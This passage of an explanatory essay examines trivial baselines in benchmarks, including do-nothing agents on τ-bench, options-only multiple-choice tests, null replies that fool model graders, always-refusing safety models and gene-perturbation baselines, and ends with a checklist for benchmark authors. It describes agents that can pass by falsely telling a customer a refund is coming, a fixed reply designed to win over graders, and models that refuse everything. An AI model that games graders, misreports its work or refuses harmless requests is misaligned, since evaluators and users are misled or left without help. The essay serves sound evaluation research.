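| o3, general-purpose scaffold | 20% |
| GPT-5, general-purpose scaffold | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, general-purpose scaffold | 54% |
| o4-mini High, tool-calling scaffold | 56% |

o4-mini scored 18% with one scaffold and 56% with the other, so a low score here may reflect the scaffold as much as the model. RoBERTa's results on Winograd sentences also depended on the task format.

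GPT-5 passed 15 of the 50 tasks, and the do-nothing agent passed 19. The gap is too small to mean much, but GPT-5 must have failed at least four of the tasks that the do-nothing agent passed, presumably by changing a booking it should have left alone. Those 19 tasks usefully test restraint, so deleting them would be a mistake, but an agent can get full credit on them without reading the request.

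τ-bench also reports how often an agent passes the same task k times in a row. The do-nothing agent scores 38% for every k, while the scores of less consistent agents fall as k rises. The code repository for Sierra's *tau-bench* lists 20.0% for GPT-4o and 22.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet at k = 4. A measure meant to be stricter thus puts the do-nothing agent further ahead.

### What changed in τ-bench

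The benchmark's successor, *τ²-Bench* (2025), splits the grading into separate checks on the database, the information the agent gives the customer, the actions it takes, and written statements about the conversation. Sierra's later release, *τ³-Bench*, corrects wrong expected actions and tightens the grading. Many of the corrections came from outside audits. Sierra's announcement doesn't mention the do-nothing agent.

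The do-nothing agent still scores well. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, tried it on 146 airline and banking tasks in τ²-bench. It got full marks on 23, all of them airline tasks. *Divergent Paths* (2026) puts the airline set at 50 tasks, which would make the agent's airline score 46%, higher than in 2025. Sierra added the banking tasks in τ³-Bench, so Zhang and colleagues probably used that version's corrected airline tasks too.

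The corrections may even have raised the do-nothing score. A Princeton leaderboard, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, keeps only 26 of the original 50 tasks. It leaves out some of the others because their answer keys cancel flights that the policy forbids cancelling. If Sierra corrected such a key instead of dropping the task, the correct outcome would be an unchanged database, and an agent that did nothing would pass one more task.

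Stronger models now score well above the do-nothing agent. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports 1,404 passes in 1,797 airline runs (78%) by eight model families, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, though those runs may predate some of the corrections. The 78% is hard to interpret because the do-nothing agent passes 46% of the tasks. A model that passed 39 of 50 tasks, including all 23 that need no action, would have passed 16 of the other 27, or 59%. If it failed some of the 23 by wrongly changing bookings, it would have passed more than 16 of the 27. Reporting the two groups separately would distinguish these cases, and the do-nothing agent would score 100% on the first group and 0% on the second.

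The same paper looks for "false success" only among failed runs, because it assumes every passing run completed its task correctly. The do-nothing result undermines that assumption, because on any of the 23 tasks an agent could leave the booking alone, tell the customer a refund is on its way, and pass.

Sierra could close this gap with checks it already has, by requiring the agent to look up the booking or to tell the customer that the airline can't make the change. But according to Zhang and colleagues, neither expected tool calls nor required information counts towards the score on the 23 tasks. The written statements about the conversation, which a model has to judge, don't count towards the score on any task.

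### Other agent benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues found that a do-nothing agent passes 4.4% of tasks in WebArena, which tests agents on websites. Some of the questions have no answer, and the language model that grades them accepts an empty reply. A do-nothing agent fails all 72 tasks that Zhang and colleagues could test from Terminal-Bench 4.0 and TB-Science 0.1, where agents work at a computer's command line.

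Grading can be unsound even when the do-nothing agent scores 0%. Zhang and colleagues also made "near-misses" by taking a correct solution and removing one step or slightly changing one value. On 33 of the τ²-bench tasks, the grading program rejects the do-nothing agent but accepts at least one near-miss. On the average task in this group, it rejects only 53% of the near-misses. In DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, they removed one block of changes at a time from the reference solution, and on 36 of 106 tasks at least one incomplete version still got full marks.

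*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) audits 150 runs that benchmarks had marked as failures, to see which ones deserved to pass. Its sample contains no passing runs, so it can't be used to estimate how many passes were undeserved. Running a do-nothing agent is an easy way to find some undeserved passes, because nobody has to inspect the agent's work to know that it did nothing.

### Answer options without the question

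One trivial baseline for a multiple-choice test is a constant guess, such as always choosing the most common letter. A stronger one is a system given the options but not the question, much as a hypothesis-only model for an inference task is given the hypothesis without the premise.

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four open models only the answer options from three tests: ARC (school science), MMLU (academic subjects) and HellaSwag (choosing how a scene continues). They didn't train the models. Each prompt showed 5 to 25 solved examples with the questions removed, then a new set of four options. The models clearly beat the constant guess in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test. The largest gain was on HellaSwag, where LLaMA-2 scored 58.5%, about 33 points above the constant guess.

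One possible cause is that the models had seen the test items in training. To check, Balepur and colleagues gave the models the questions but left the options blank, removed them, or replaced all four with the right answer. Only a model that remembered the correct letter could do well, and accuracy beat the constant guess in only one case, by a small margin. Memorised letters are therefore an unlikely explanation, but a model might still have recognised the wording of a right answer, since it could not compare that wording with the wrong options in any of these prompts.

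They next asked whether each option gives itself away or whether the model has to compare them. The model judged every option alone as true or false, and they turned its judgements into a four-way score:

- 1/k if it accepted k options, including the right one
- 0 if it accepted some options but not the right one
- 1/4 if it accepted none.

On ARC and MMLU, the models did better when they saw all four options together, so comparing options seems to help. For example, if three options are odd numbers and one is even, a model may pick the even one. On HellaSwag, two of the models did better judging the options one at a time. People wrote the right endings and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style may be enough to identify many answers.

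A high options-only score can also involve real reasoning. Balepur and colleagues asked LLaMA-2 to guess the missing question and then answer it. They looked at 43 ARC items where the model chose the right option and its invented question was answerable. In 42% of these, the invented question meant the same as the original. A model that can do this knows some science, so subtracting its whole options-only score as undeserved would be wrong.

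Balepur and colleagues recommend reporting the options-only score beside the constant guess. In their study, larger models tended to score higher than smaller ones when the question was withheld, so authors should measure this baseline again with current models instead of relying on the 2024 figures.

### Fixed replies to a model grader

Many tests of chatbots use a language model to grade free-text replies. In AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard-Auto, the grader compares each reply with one from a reference model. In MT-Bench, it scores each reply out of ten.

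*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) describes a "null model" that gives the same irrelevant reply to every instruction. It had an 86.5% win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 after a correction for length, and it scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 on MT-Bench. These results were level with the top of the rankings.

These scores aren't quite equivalent to 65.1% on WNLI. A developer could reach 65.1% by accident if training produced a model that always gives the same answer, but the researchers designed their fixed reply to fool the grader. An ordinary fixed reply, such as a polite request for more detail, would probably score far lower. Benchmark creators need the ordinary reply's score to know how much credit an honest but useless system gets, and the designed reply's score to know how much a dishonest developer could gain.

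Model graders also reject good answers. MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, uses a single model to grade answers to all 500 of its tasks against lists of facts. When Zhang and colleagues submitted the reference facts word for word, the grader gave full marks on only 475 tasks, so even a perfect system's expected score is about 95%. The grader also changed its verdict on 72 tasks when it marked the same answer twice, and it rejected a correct paraphrase on 47 tasks. Its instructions allow numbers to be off by up to 5%, but it failed answers that were 4% off on 100 tasks and passed answers that were 6% off on 40.

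If a benchmark measures scores from the baseline, these errors affect both ends of the scale. The fixed reply's score sets the bottom, and the reference answer's score sets the top, which may be below 100%.

### Models that refuse everything

A simple safety test measures the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. Refusal is the right answer to every item, so a model that refuses every request scores 100%, although it is useless. The test also has to include harmless requests, so that this constant guess no longer gets a perfect score.

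Suppose a test has 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. One model refuses all 200. Another refuses 95 of the harmful requests and answers 90 of the harmless ones. The first model looks safer on the harmful requests alone, with a score of 100% against 95%. But balanced accuracy, which averages the scores on the two kinds of request, is 50% for the first model and 92.5% for the second. It is better to report both scores than only their average, because helping with a dangerous request may be much worse than refusing a harmless one.

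The harmless requests also have to resemble the harmful ones. If they are all about recipes and holidays, a filter that refuses any message containing "kill" could do well without understanding the requests. That filter would wrongly refuse a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. Winograd twins work on the same principle.

For agents, the equivalent of a model that always refuses is an agent that does nothing. Kapoor and colleagues found agents booking flights with the wrong credit card, a mistake the do-nothing agent never makes. They also point out that web benchmarks give a score of zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's card details. Task success alone therefore doesn't capture the harm of the leak, but a safety score alone can't distinguish a careful agent from one that does nothing.

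### Gene perturbation, a disputed tie with the average

Biology has a close counterpart to the WNLI tie. Researchers can turn a gene's activity up or down in living cells and measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. There are too many combinations of genes to test them all, so several groups have built deep-learning models to predict the results. Some are foundation models, pretrained on data from millions of cells much as BERT was pretrained on text.

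Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared seven such models, five of them foundation models, with deliberately simple predictions. Their first test used cells in which experimenters had activated 100 single genes and 124 pairs. They trained the models on all the single genes and half the pairs, then had them predict the other 62 pairs. The simple prediction adds the two separate effects:

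prediction for A and B together = result for A + result for B − result for untouched cells.

Every deep model had a substantially larger error than this sum, which uses no data on gene pairs. The sum can't predict interactions, where two genes together have an unexpected effect. For interactions, the simple baseline was to predict no change from untouched cells, and no model beat it.

The second test used genes that had not been perturbed in the training data. One baseline predicted the average result over all the training perturbations, whichever gene was perturbed. None of the deep models tested consistently beat this baseline or a small linear model.

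Earlier papers had used weaker baselines. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS*, which introduced one of the seven models, uses a trivial baseline for single genes that assumes no change. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues say the linear model used for comparison in another paper also seems to have defaulted to predicting no change for new genes. Other teams have since found similar ties. *Systema* (2025) reports that simple averages do about as well as three established models on ten datasets. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, describe a simple method that outperforms the best deep models.

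### Whether the metrics are to blame

One reply is that the usual metrics favour predicting the average. Perturbed cells can differ from untouched ones in ways that have little to do with which gene the experimenters perturbed. An average captures this shared change, and *Systema* proposes ways to evaluate models on the effects specific to each perturbation.

A small calculation shows how a metric could hide real knowledge. Suppose a model and the average both get the shared change right, and d is the further change specific to one gene. The average predicts nothing about d, so its squared error is |d|². Suppose the model predicts a specific change of the right overall size, with correlation r to the true one. Its squared error is

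2(1 − r)|d|².

This is smaller than |d|² only if r is above 0.5. A model with a correlation of 0.4 has a squared error 20% larger than the average's, even though its predictions contain some information about individual genes and the average contains none. Multiplying its specific predictions by 0.4 would reduce the squared error to 0.84|d|², which beats the average. So a model may lose to the average because its specific predictions are too large. Accuracy on WNLI can similarly hide a weak skill.

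The 2026 review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* says many benchmarks favour simple baselines, but several newer ones have looked at metrics on which foundation models do better. It says "the jury is still out" and calls for researchers to choose metrics that suit the intended use.

Metrics are unlikely to be the whole explanation. In the test on pairs, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found that, for most genes, three of the foundation models made the same prediction whatever the perturbation. A better metric can't reveal knowledge of perturbations in predictions that don't vary with them. The researchers also got the same overall result on pairs when they used a correlation measure or other selections of genes.

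In the second test, a linear model that had learned from perturbation experiments on a different cell line consistently beat everything else, including the average. This is the strongest evidence that a better model could score higher on that test. Pretraining on ordinary cell data gave little benefit. Together, these results suggest that the training data is a large part of the problem, though the study covered only four datasets, all from cancer cells, and limited fine-tuning to three days.

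In July 2026, *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models Across Four Datasets* reported the result in its title for a related task, predicting how a new group of cells will respond to a known stimulus. Some developers of new models have begun to include stronger baselines. *PerturbNet predicts single-cell responses to unseen chemical and genetic perturbations*, for example, compares its model with the linear one from Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues.

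### A checklist for benchmark authors

Benchmark developers should run every trivial system that fits their format and report the scores in the main results table, using the same metrics as for the models.

- For a fixed set of answers, report the constant guess under each metric and uniform random guessing. If developers will report their best of several tries, add the best of the same number of random guessers.
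- For items with several parts, test a current model on each part alone, including the options without the question.
- For agents, run one that does nothing and one that outputs everything it can read. Add a few near-misses made from correct solutions.
- For a model grader, submit an empty reply, an ordinary fixed reply and a fixed reply designed to fool it. Submit the reference answer too, both word for word and paraphrased.
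- For safety tests, include a model that always refuses, one that always complies and a keyword filter, and score harmless requests separately from harmful ones.
- For numerical predictions, report "no change", the training average and a simple linear model.
- Where a trivial system passes many items, give every model's score on those items and on the rest.
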